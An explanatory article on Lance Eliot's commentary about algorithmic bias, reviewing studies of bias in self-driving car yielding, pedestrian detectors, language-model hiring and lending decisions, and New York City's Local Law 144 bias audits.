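# Lance Eliot on algorithmic bias and discrimination in AI systems

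## Who is Lance Eliot, and how does he say AI systems become biased?

Lance Eliot is a consultant and writer on artificial intelligence and the law. He founded and runs Techbrium, a company through which he advises law firms about AI, and he writes a column on AI for Forbes. By his own figures, the column had more than 6.8 million views when he wrote a directory profile (Eliot, 2023) and more than 8.1 million by the time of his later National Law Review biography. That biography also lists a professorship at the University of Southern California, where he headed an AI laboratory, and earlier work as a technology executive and venture capitalist. He has held a fellowship at the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics. Between July 2020 and December 2022, he also wrote about 70 columns on AI and law for the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

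One of Eliot's subjects is algorithmic bias, an AI system's systematic tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Most AI systems use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples, called training data, and applies them to new cases. A bank might use its old loan decisions as training data, and a carmaker might use recordings of people driving.

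The words "without good reason" matter in that definition. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* (2021), a survey that draws on computer science, law and sociology, gives the example of a hiring algorithm that favours young applicants. Whether the algorithm discriminates against older applicants depends on whether the job justifies the preference, which hiring counts alone cannot show.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes the two forms of discrimination that American courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse than others in a similar position because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids people to base certain decisions. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice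 harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A system that never receives anyone's race can still produce disparate impact, usually through a proxy, which is a permitted piece of data, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are correlated.

### From the developers to the data

Eliot discussed where AI bias comes from in a column on racial bias and self-driving cars, published around the start of 2020. He starts with the most obvious source, the people who build the system, then turns to the algorithms and the data. A program that works by matching patterns will absorb any bias in its examples, whether or not anyone involved wanted that.

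Eliot gives the example of a system that guesses people's occupations from photographs. To add some detail, suppose that most of the surgeons in the training photographs are white men. Nobody has told the program that race or sex is related to surgery, but skin tone and facial features help it guess the right label, so it uses them and labels a Black woman in scrubs a nurse. An ordinary accuracy test may well miss the problem, because if the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the shortcut works on them too.

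This is a sound description of one mechanism. When the data contain past decisions that reflect prejudice, an algorithm will very likely reproduce them. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* lists this among the well-known causes of bias. It also lists designers, who can introduce bias through their modelling choices, and users, who can introduce it by applying a system to a population it wasn't built for. Schwartz and colleagues complain that efforts against AI bias concentrate on datasets and algorithms while overlooking institutions and people, including the development teams, who decide what data to use and whether a task needs AI at all. So the developers still matter when Eliot turns to the data, because somebody chose those photographs.

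### Crosswalks and routes

Eliot then asks how a driverless car could become racially biased. In his two examples, the car yields less readily to Black pedestrians at crosswalks or always picks routes that avoid certain neighbourhoods.

For the crosswalk case, he quotes a finding that twice as many human drivers pass Black pedestrians as white ones, and that Black pedestrians wait 32% longer to cross. Both numbers match *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014), which reports the original experiment in Portland, Oregon. Three Black and three white men in their twenties, similar in height and build and dressed identically, took turns crossing at the same marked crosswalk without traffic lights, 15 times each. Observers hidden from the drivers counted the cars that passed and timed the wait.

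Across the 88 crossings analysed, an average of 2.02 cars passed a Black pedestrian before one stopped, compared with 0.98 for a white pedestrian. Black pedestrians waited an average of 9.79 seconds and white pedestrians 7.40 seconds. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. The report gives the number of drivers as 168, while the journal version by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015) gives it as 173, but the headline results are the same.

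The first car to arrive, however, stopped about as often for either group, 55.6% of the time for white pedestrians and 48.8% for Black pedestrians. With so few crossings, chance could easily explain that gap. Most of the difference arose after the first car. Black pedestrians had to wait for two or more cars in 45.2% of crossings, compared with 22.2% for white pedestrians. Goddard and colleagues suggest that drivers may have copied the driver in front.

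The experiment was careful but small. It used six men at one crosswalk, so we can't learn much from it about women, older people or other cities. With only three men in each group, some of the difference could come from how a particular man stood or caught a driver's eye. NITC, the transport institute that funded the work, reports that others have since replicated it elsewhere. One of Eliot's other figures needs correcting. He said 60% of pedestrian deaths happen at crosswalks, but Goddard and colleagues give 60% or more for street crossings, which would include people who cross where there is no crosswalk.

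The experiment supplies the biased data for Eliot's argument. If engineers train a car on recordings of human drivers who stop less readily for Black pedestrians, the car could copy that pattern. The conditions at the crosswalk make this more plausible. Oregon law required drivers to stop only once the pedestrian had stepped into the road, and the six men stayed on the kerb, so stopping was a courtesy. Such a discretionary decision is hard to write down as a rule, which makes it tempting to have the car learn from examples instead.

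In the routing case, location acts as a proxy for race. A car can avoid a district without any information about race, but if most of the people who live there belong to one racial group, that group gets worse service. This case is also harder to judge than the crosswalk case, because there can be good reasons to route cars around a neighbourhood, such as roadworks or slow streets, and those reasons may themselves vary with the area's wealth.

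### Why deleting race may not be enough

An obvious response is to remove race from the data. An invented example with loans shows how far that goes.

In a hypothetical case, a lender approved 70% of 500 applicants in Group A and 40% of 500 in Group B. Eighty percent of Group A live in the north of the city, and 80% of Group B live in the south. Within each group, the lender approved northerners and southerners at the same rate. An engineer now deletes the group label and builds a model that scores applicants only by district.

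In the north, the lender approved 280 of 400 people from Group A and 40 of 100 from Group B, or 64% overall (320 of 500). In the south, it approved 230 of 500, or 46%. If the model approves people in each district at that district's past rate, Group A's approval rate will be 60.4% (four fifths of 64 plus one fifth of 46) and Group B's will be 49.6%. The gap between the groups shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10.8.

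The more segregated the city is, the more of the old gap remains. In this example, the remaining gap is the old gap multiplied by the square of the difference between the two groups' shares in the north. That difference is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6, and its square is 0.36. If 95% of each group lived on its own side, the factor would be 0.81 and the remaining gap would be 24.3 points. Real applications contain many more clues than a district, and together they can identify a group much more closely than any one of them.

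The model can also make the bias worse. If it approves anyone whose district had a past approval rate above 50%, everyone in the north gets a loan and nobody in the south does.

| Invented loan example | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Model approves each district at its past rate | 60.4% | 49.6% | 10.8 points |
| Model approves only districts above 50% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

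Neither model uses the group label, and the second has doubled the original gap. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* says more generally that residential areas can act as proxies for ethnicity, and that deleting protected characteristics often makes a system much less accurate as well.

### Eliot's remedies, and his doubts

Eliot's own remedies are for engineers to examine the training data for bias, analyse the trained model, and pursue explainable AI, meaning methods that show which factors led a system to its output.

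Examining the data is hard because driving footage doesn't come with labels for each pedestrian's race or age. To check pedestrian detection for bias in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) had to add 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels by hand, using two annotators and an arbitrator to settle disagreements.

Some researchers in explainable AI build models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. Others leave the model alone and change one input at a time, such as where the applicant lives, to see whether the decision changes. *Bias and Discrimination in AI* warns that large neural networks are difficult to trace, that outsiders can rarely see the source code, and that a clean decision process can still give discriminatory results if the training data or the use is at fault. For the loan model, an accurate explanation would be "district", which sounds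 harmless. To learn that district is a proxy for group membership, someone has to compare outcomes between the groups, which requires the label that the engineer deleted.

Eliot also doubted two other approaches, testing and hand-coded rules. The Portland results support his doubts about testing. The study needed 88 staged crossings, with matched clothing and a controlled approach, to establish a difference of 2.4 seconds at one crosswalk. Finding a gap half that size with the same confidence would take roughly four times as many crossings, and tests would also have to cover every other manoeuvre a car makes.

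Eliot's doubt about rules seems less convincing, at least for crosswalks. Goddard and colleagues argue that bias enters where drivers have discretion, so they propose something close to a rule, with signals that pedestrians can activate to make stopping mandatory. A car that stops for everyone waiting at a crosswalk can't treat them differently, provided it sees them all. Rules are harder to write for routing, since nobody could list in advance every way a choice of route might disadvantage a neighbourhood.

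### What pedestrian research has found since

When Eliot wrote the column, he noted that too few driverless cars were on the road to tell whether they were biased. Researchers have since studied the question indirectly, by testing the software that finds pedestrians in camera images.

The results only partly support the worry about race. Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images and compared their miss rates, the share of pedestrians each failed to find. The detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 points. The average gap was 1.19 points between women and men, and 0.44 points between light and dark skin, with light-skinned pedestrians missed slightly more often. Neither of these two gaps was statistically significant. At night the detectors did worse for everybody and the gap between the sexes widened, with 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men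 missed.

The skin-tone result deserves some caution because it rests on 789 dark-skinned pedestrians from a single American dataset. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which detectors were 2.8% less precise for darker-skinned people in low light. The evidence on race is therefore mixed, but all eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults.

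Li and colleagues attribute detectors' trouble with children to size, because children take up fewer pixels and detectors struggle with small objects of any kind. Eliot's account would suggest a data problem instead, and children made up only about 3% of the pedestrians with age labels, which looks like under-representation. If size is most of the explanation, a sharper camera would help more than adding photographs of children.

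Khoshkdahan and colleagues give another reason to doubt that a group's share of the data fully explains how well detectors perform on it. They tested how posture affected detection of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, again with eight detectors. The detectors were more likely to miss people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side. Missing people seen from the side is worrying because that is how a person crossing the road looks to an oncoming car. About three quarters of the pedestrians in the test images had straight arms, so the detectors did worse on the majority, though the training sets may differ. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and also the smallest gaps between groups, which suggests that improving overall accuracy also makes detectors somewhat fairer.

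The Drive's *Racist Self-Driving Cars Concerns Are (Well-Intentioned) Clickbait* objects to this whole line of research. It points out that radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can't register skin colour, and that most developers use both alongside cameras. This is a fairly strong reply about detection, but it doesn't address Eliot's crosswalk case, where the car has already detected the pedestrian and the question is whether it stops.

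### Yielding decisions and generative AI

That question has become easier to test because some researchers now propose letting general-purpose AI models make driving decisions. These are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and related models that also take in images. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for the behaviour Eliot described. They described in text 3,157 real street scenes in which a pedestrian was about to cross, made copies that differed only in a detail about the pedestrian, and asked four language models whether the car should stop.

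Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text gave no gender and for 61% when it described a woman. It stopped for only 10% of pedestrians described as paralysed. The model may have treated "paralysed" as a sign that the person would not step out, but that would still be worrying. Llama-3.1 almost always stopped, though its rate fell to 95% for paralysed pedestrians. GPT-4o, the one large model in the group, also nearly always stopped, and its few significant differences were around half a percentage point.

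With images, one model, Qwen-2.5-VL, stopped for 7% of the pedestrians it classed as fair-skinned and none it classed as dark-skinned, which resembles the Portland result. Another, SPHINX, stopped twice as often for people it classed as Black as for those it classed as white. All of these answers concern scenes where the same model had already classed the pedestrian as intending to cross and the car as needing to stop. The low rates therefore mean that the models' answers were contradictory, which makes the models unfit to control a car regardless of bias.

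The results from Yoldas and colleagues support Eliot's broad claim that a system can acquire group-dependent behaviour that nobody programmed. They give less support to the more specific claim that the machine copies human drivers, because the biases differ in direction between models. The tests also used still images and text, and mostly small models. Neither this benchmark nor the two detection studies included observations of driverless cars on the road, which Eliot had said were missing.

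The data explanation also applies to generative AI, which produces text and images, but here the training data are a large part of everything people have written. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases*, the researcher Charlesworth notes that this material often represents women as more passive than men. Charlesworth worries more about the dominance of English, which brings its own assumptions about social groups into the models. Eliot recommends examining training data for bias, which is a far larger job at this scale than it is for a bank's loan files.

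In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, a position paper written to provoke discussion, Resnik (2025) argues that harmful bias follows inevitably from how these models are currently designed, and that fixing it would mean reconsidering the design from its foundations. If that is right, Eliot's first two remedies can only reduce the problem. The yielding tests suggest that reducing it could still matter a lot, since models of the same basic design differed so much. Most of GPT-4o's gaps were too small to be statistically significant, while Qwen-3 stopped about 70% of the time for the median group and 10% of the time for pedestrians described as paralysed. GPT-4o's gaps were small partly because it stopped for almost everybody.

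## Does replacing human judgment with AI make hiring and lending fairer?

AI systems that pick up bias from human decisions could still improve on human judgment. Eliot discusses this idea in his Forbes column *AI Ethics Saying That AI Should Be Especially Deployed When Human Biases Are Aplenty*. He opens by warning that replacing biased people with AI is less straightforward than it seems, and that many systems already in use have racial and gender biases. Hiring and lending are good places to test the idea because researchers have measured how people discriminate in both.

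### People as the yardstick

*AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, an article from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that an AI system only has to be less biased than the people who would otherwise decide. It says developers can test a system by isolating criteria such as race, then correct it with better data, whereas human experts rely on stereotypes and resist admitting mistakes.

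The point about testing is strong, because a researcher can show a model the same résumé under two names and repeat this thousands of times, which would be impractical with a recruiter. But the article asserts that AI can usually outperform people without providing measurements of either.

One argument against replacing human judgment is that an automated tool reaches far more people than any one biased recruiter could (The AI Downside, *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem*, 2026). Suppose that five employers each wrongly reject 20% of a group's qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will wrongly reject about 1 in 3,000 of these applicants. If they all use the same model, and it judges an applicant the same way each time, all five will wrongly reject 1 in 5. The average rejection rate is 20% in both cases, so comparing averages would miss the difference.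 But real recruiters share many stereotypes, so their mistakes aren't independent and the true difference is smaller.

Another argument, for which the evidence is thin, is that keeping a human in charge achieves little because people may defer to the machine. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes a mortgage applicant who was denied at the last moment, and about 15 loan officers looked at the denial but couldn't resolve it. This is a single case, and the loan officers may have wanted to override the system but lacked the power to do so.

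In an interview for International Business Times' *AI Was Supposed to Eliminate Human Bias. It Is Amplifying It Instead* (2026), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji warns that AI models have absorbed "all of the problems of human thinking". Absorbing a bias is different from amplifying it, and telling them apart requires measuring bias in people as well as in the model.

A model should be compared with whoever would otherwise make the decision. If a model with a 2-point gap between groups would replace recruiters with a 5-point gap, rejecting it because it is biased leaves applicants worse off. The same model would do harm if it replaced recruiters who had no gap.

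### Hiring

The standard way to measure employer bias is to send employers made-up résumés that are equivalent except for the name and count the callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, summarise two such experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones in Boston and Chicago, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

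Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known early attempt to automate this kind of screening. According to The AI Downside, which draws on a 2018 Reuters report, Amazon trained the tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of at least two women's colleges. Amazon stopped the tool from penalising those signals but then dropped the project because it couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't find other proxies for gender.

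The episode gives some support to both sides. Amazon could find out which words lowered an applicant's score, which is hard to do with a recruiter, but the correction ITIF has in mind turned out to be difficult. The story doesn't show whether the tool was worse than Amazon's own recruiters, because it has no figures on how they treated the same CVs.

Gao and colleagues make a more direct comparison by repeating the matched-résumé experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and built 24,024 pairs of candidates who had the same education, work history, age and gender and differed only in name. Each model played a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen. The researchers tested for gender differences with 48,048 pairs on 13 of the models.

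GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

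In the selection below, a positive gap favours white or male candidates. The last column, calculated from Gao and colleagues' counts, shows how often swapping a white name for a Black one changed the answer in either direction.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Pairs where the name changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
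| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |

Eleven of the 13 later models had race gaps smaller than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers, but the percentage points aren't really comparable. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, so its 2.12-point gap meant only about 2% more callbacks for white names, compared with 50% more in Boston and Chicago. The model's gap is proportionally larger in rejections, since it turned down roughly 10% of Black-named candidates and 8% of white-named ones. An employer who can interview only one applicant in fifteen would need a much stricter model, and the gap might change.

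GPT-5.4-mini has no significant gap on race or gender, yet the name changed its answer more often than it changed GPT-3.5-turbo's. The changes cancelled out, so a company that used the model would treat the two groups about equally on average while deciding some individual applications based on a name.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of the models first overshot and then settled closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they have only one model from before the reversal. The postings also contained just the employer, job title, location and date, so the models had little information for matching candidates to jobs.

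Other experiments have had different results. The AI Downside reports that in 2024 Wilson and Caliskan, at the University of Washington, put names associated with different groups on 554 real CVs and tested them against more than 500 job listings. The models preferred white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names about 11% of the time. Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no detectable race or gender bias in a small number of models. Gao and colleagues object that the CVs in that study differed in education and experience, so the effect of a name is hard to isolate.

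The difference in task probably explains part of the conflict with the 85% figure. Wilson and Caliskan had the models rank CVs, so if two CVs are otherwise equal, even a tiny preference for one name decides the order every time. In a yes-or-no test, the same preference matters only for candidates close to the cutoff. The 85% figure measures how often white names came out ahead, but not by how much. The choice of models could also matter, and the two experiments don't separate these explanations.

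### Lenders that use algorithms

Lenders replaced some human judgment with algorithms well before chatbots existed. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) compared online "FinTech" lenders, which set rates by algorithm, with lenders that meet borrowers face to face. They studied mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that take on the risk of default at a set price. Once that price is accounted for, the borrower's risk can't justify a higher rate.

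Latino and Black borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on purchase mortgages. The FinTech lenders discriminated 40% less on rates than the face-to-face lenders, and did not discriminate on approvals.

The 40% figure has not held up well. MReport's *Are Algorithms Biased?* describes an earlier draft in which minority borrowers paid an extra 5.3 basis points at FinTech lenders, nearly the same as the 5.6 at lenders overall. The abstract of the published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), no longer includes the 40% figure. It reports similar disparities at both kinds of lender for mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and lower FinTech disparities only for some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

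*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that automated underwriting is associated with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in their cost. If that is right, whether automation looks fairer depends on whether one compares approvals or prices.

Human lending decisions may also be less biased than one would expect. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, compares lenders' decisions with the recommendations of race-blind government underwriting software. Minority applicants had lower credit scores and more debt, and such risk factors explained most of the difference in denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. The race-blind software also approved minority applicants less often, so an algorithm that perfectly imitated it would leave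 most of the difference in place.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) examined the profits on 79,251 loans from 2019, using unusually good access to a US platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human involvement. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. A higher return from one group suggests that its members are paying too much.

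Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. So the pricing favoured Black borrowers and men. The lender didn't intend this, since its profit targets were among the highest for those two groups.

Coots and colleagues couldn't see the platform's risk scores, so they trained a substitute model on the same data. The substitute underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and overestimated them for women. Adding each applicant's race and gender to the model corrected the errors, but US law forbids lenders to do this. It would also have cut approvals for Black applicants by 3 points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Leaving race out therefore benefited Black borrowers in this case, even though it made the risk estimates less accurate. The researchers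 had to infer race and gender from names and other data. The platform had no loan officers, so they also couldn't tell how people would have priced the same loans.

### Language models as loan officers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, combining a stated race (Black or white) with one of three credit scores, and asked the model whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and recommended rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Seven other models showed a similar pattern.

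Lenders wouldn't normally tell the model an applicant's race, so the versions with weaker clues are more realistic. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) give those results in slides on the same study.

| What the model saw | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | None | 0.14 points |
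| Only a name associated with a race | 1.3 points | 0.10 points |
| Only a city with many or few Black residents | 0.3 points, not significant | 0.06 points |

With the instruction, the bias "virtually disappeared", according to a Lehigh University news article (2024). The 2025 version of the paper supports this for approvals, but 40% of the gap in interest rates remained.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, doubt that such instructions are enough and worry that a prompt hides the bias without removing it. They ran five open models from 2024 on similar tasks and found that minority applicants did worse on average, though the direction of the bias could depend on the question. For example, when the prompt gave only a man's race and credit score, one model, Mistral, quoted Black men with low scores higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving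 them. Their alternative, adjusting the model's internal activity, reduced the racial gap by about a third on average.

Newer results partly support that worry. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name. Gemma-3, an open model from Google, approved 27.27% of the white-named applicants and 27.13% of the Black-named ones, and the name changed the decision in only 22 pairs. Two other models showed no gap either. All three still distinguished internally between the two sets of names, and in two of them the researchers could make that information change decisions. The models had learned to ignore race in this task, which is an improvement for applicants, but a later modification could undo it.

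One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, the model that favoured Black names by 3 points in the hiring experiment. Both experiments signalled race only through names, and 1,500 pairs would probably have been enough to detect a gap that large. So the same model can be biased in one task and not in another, and a company can't rely on a test that somebody else ran for a different purpose.

Testing only the final decision can also miss bias in the steps before it. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, added deposits from invented companies to bank statements and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models flagged deposits from companies with non-English names 64.9 percentage points more often than deposits from companies with English names. A foreign-sounding name is some evidence of a foreign payment, so part of this gap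 may be reasonable, and a human clerk might make the same guess. But if a flag leads to extra paperwork or delay, applicants whose employers have foreign-sounding names would bear most of it.

Bowen and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with human lenders by asking it what rate it would have charged on 1,000 mortgages that lenders issued in 2022. After adjustment for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the human lenders charged Black borrowers 0.03 percentage points more than white borrowers. GPT-4 Turbo would have charged them 0.06 points more when it wasn't given their race and 0.43 points more when it was. Only the last gap is statistically significant. Black borrowers fell behind on payments about as often as white borrowers, so the extra charge had no basis in risk.

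A model that knows the applicant's race would therefore have been much worse than the lenders it replaced. The sample is too small to tell whether a race-blind model would have been better or worse. The lenders' gap of 0.03 points has a margin of error of about 0.14 points either way, so it is consistent with both the 0.079-point gap that Bartlett and colleagues found in 2019 and no gap.

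## Do audits and legal liability work as remedies?

One possible remedy for biased hiring software is to require every employer to test the tools it uses. New York City has required this since July 2023, under Local Law 144. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The law covers certain automated tools that help decide who gets hired or promoted, for jobs in the city and remote jobs tied to an office there. An independent auditor must test the tool for racial and gender bias each year, and the employer must post the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, this notice must also state which qualifications the tool assesses, where its data come from and how to request another process.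 The employer can refuse such a request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

The penalty is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. At the top rate, a year of violations would cost $547,500. The maximum is uncertain because the law doesn't make clear whether to count violations per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

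### What an audit measures

The main number in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 54 of 150 women. The rates are 50% and 36%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.36 divided by 0.50, or 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible disparate impact and deserves a closer look. This tool would have had to select six more women to reach 0.80.

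A ratio of 0.72 doesn't prove discrimination, since the men and women who applied may differ in their qualifications. The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. In this example, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 100. If the tool had selected 10 of 20 men and 5 of 15 women, the ratio would be lower, at 0.67, but chance could easily explain it.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on a bad audit result. The City of New York (2025) lists this among the law's limitations in a data profile. An employer can post the 0.72 result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

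The city's rules also allow employers that use the same vendor's tool to pool their data for an audit, as long as each contributes its own. Pooling gives a larger sample, but it can hide a problem at one company.

| Invented pooled audit | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a low pass mark | 80 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Company with a high pass mark | 20 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 0.60 |
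| Both companies combined | 100 of 200 | 84 of 200 | 0.84 |

The company with the high pass mark could post a ratio of 0.84 when its own is 0.60.

### Eliot's forecast of a debacle

In a Forbes column written before the law took effect, Eliot expected loopholes, omissions and a lack of specificity to undermine it and cause problems for employers, according to We Count's *AI Ethics and the Looming Debacle*, a catalogue entry from the Inclusive Design Research Centre.

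The final rules contain a large loophole. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the tool's score at 40%, and an interview and a work test at 30% each, has to commission an audit. If it weighted all three equally, it could use the same software without one. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

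The audits also omit age and disability, covering only sex, race and ethnicity. Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically reasonable, since ratios for very small groups are unstable, but it removed 20% of the impact ratios from the audits in *Null Compliance*, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

An article in Tech Policy Press similarly complained that the standards for audits were not specific enough. It also argued that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was the wrong enforcer because the city's Commission on Human Rights knew far more about civil rights law. The department held two rounds of public comment before issuing the final rules in April 2023, but it remained the enforcer.

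*Null Compliance* provides the best early evidence of how employers responded. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for audits and notices. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases from violations, which the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers also studied mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, only a few months after enforcement began, so other employers may have behaved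 differently.

The audits that employers posted are probably more favorable than the ones they didn't. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.80, the threshold under the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had shown two ratios below 0.80.

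Eliot was right to expect the law's loopholes and omissions to weaken it. His concern about employers has less support so far, since most of the employers that answered the survey had concluded that they were exempt.

### Bad design or weak enforcement?

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), his auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team found 17 potential problems among the same 32 companies.

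The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It is unclear how much has changed since. In an August 2026 legal overview, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still present the Comptroller's findings as the notable development in the law. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

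The misrouted calls and missed problems are enforcement failures that the city could fix without changing the law. Checking what companies have posted requires no special powers. But even perfect enforcement would leave the weighting loophole open and age bias untested, and an employer with a ratio of 0.72 would still comply if it posted the number.

Some of the weak enforcement also follows from the law's design. The law relies on complaints, but people can hardly complain about software they don't know about. It also gives the department no power to search for undisclosed tools and gives applicants no right to sue. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DiNapoli's office notes that the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The design therefore seems to be the bigger problem.

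Eliot has also discussed warning labels for AI. Desmond's *AI Warning Labels, Bias Bounties Aim at Identifying and Managing Unfair AI* quotes a Forbes column in which Eliot says that developers may not notice biases buried in a model's mathematics. He proposed four label levels, from "danger" through "warning" and "caution" down to "notification". He doubted that companies would add the labels out of altruism, and expected little public demand for them until more people realised that AI was doing harm.

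New York's notice to candidates resembles the lowest of those levels, because candidates learn that a tool is in use but not how it treats people like them. Its record suggests that labels will do little if companies decide for themselves whether they have to display one.

Desmond also describes other researchers' idea of bias bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find bias. Twitter paid a graduate student, Bogdan Kulynych, $3,500 for work on its image-cropping algorithm. Bounties could reduce reliance on auditors the employer hires, but outsiders would need access to the tool. With hiring software, even the employer and its auditor usually can't see the vendor's model or training data.

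### Who answers for a discriminatory tool?

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but most of them rent their tools from vendors. Two New York State bills described by Fisher Phillips would let applicants sue both the employer and the developer. For now, the main test of whether a vendor can be liable is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening tools and never received an offer. In February 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). The court accepted that Workday might be liable as an agent of the employers. The reasoning is that discrimination law should still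 apply when an employer hands part of its hiring decision to a vendor.

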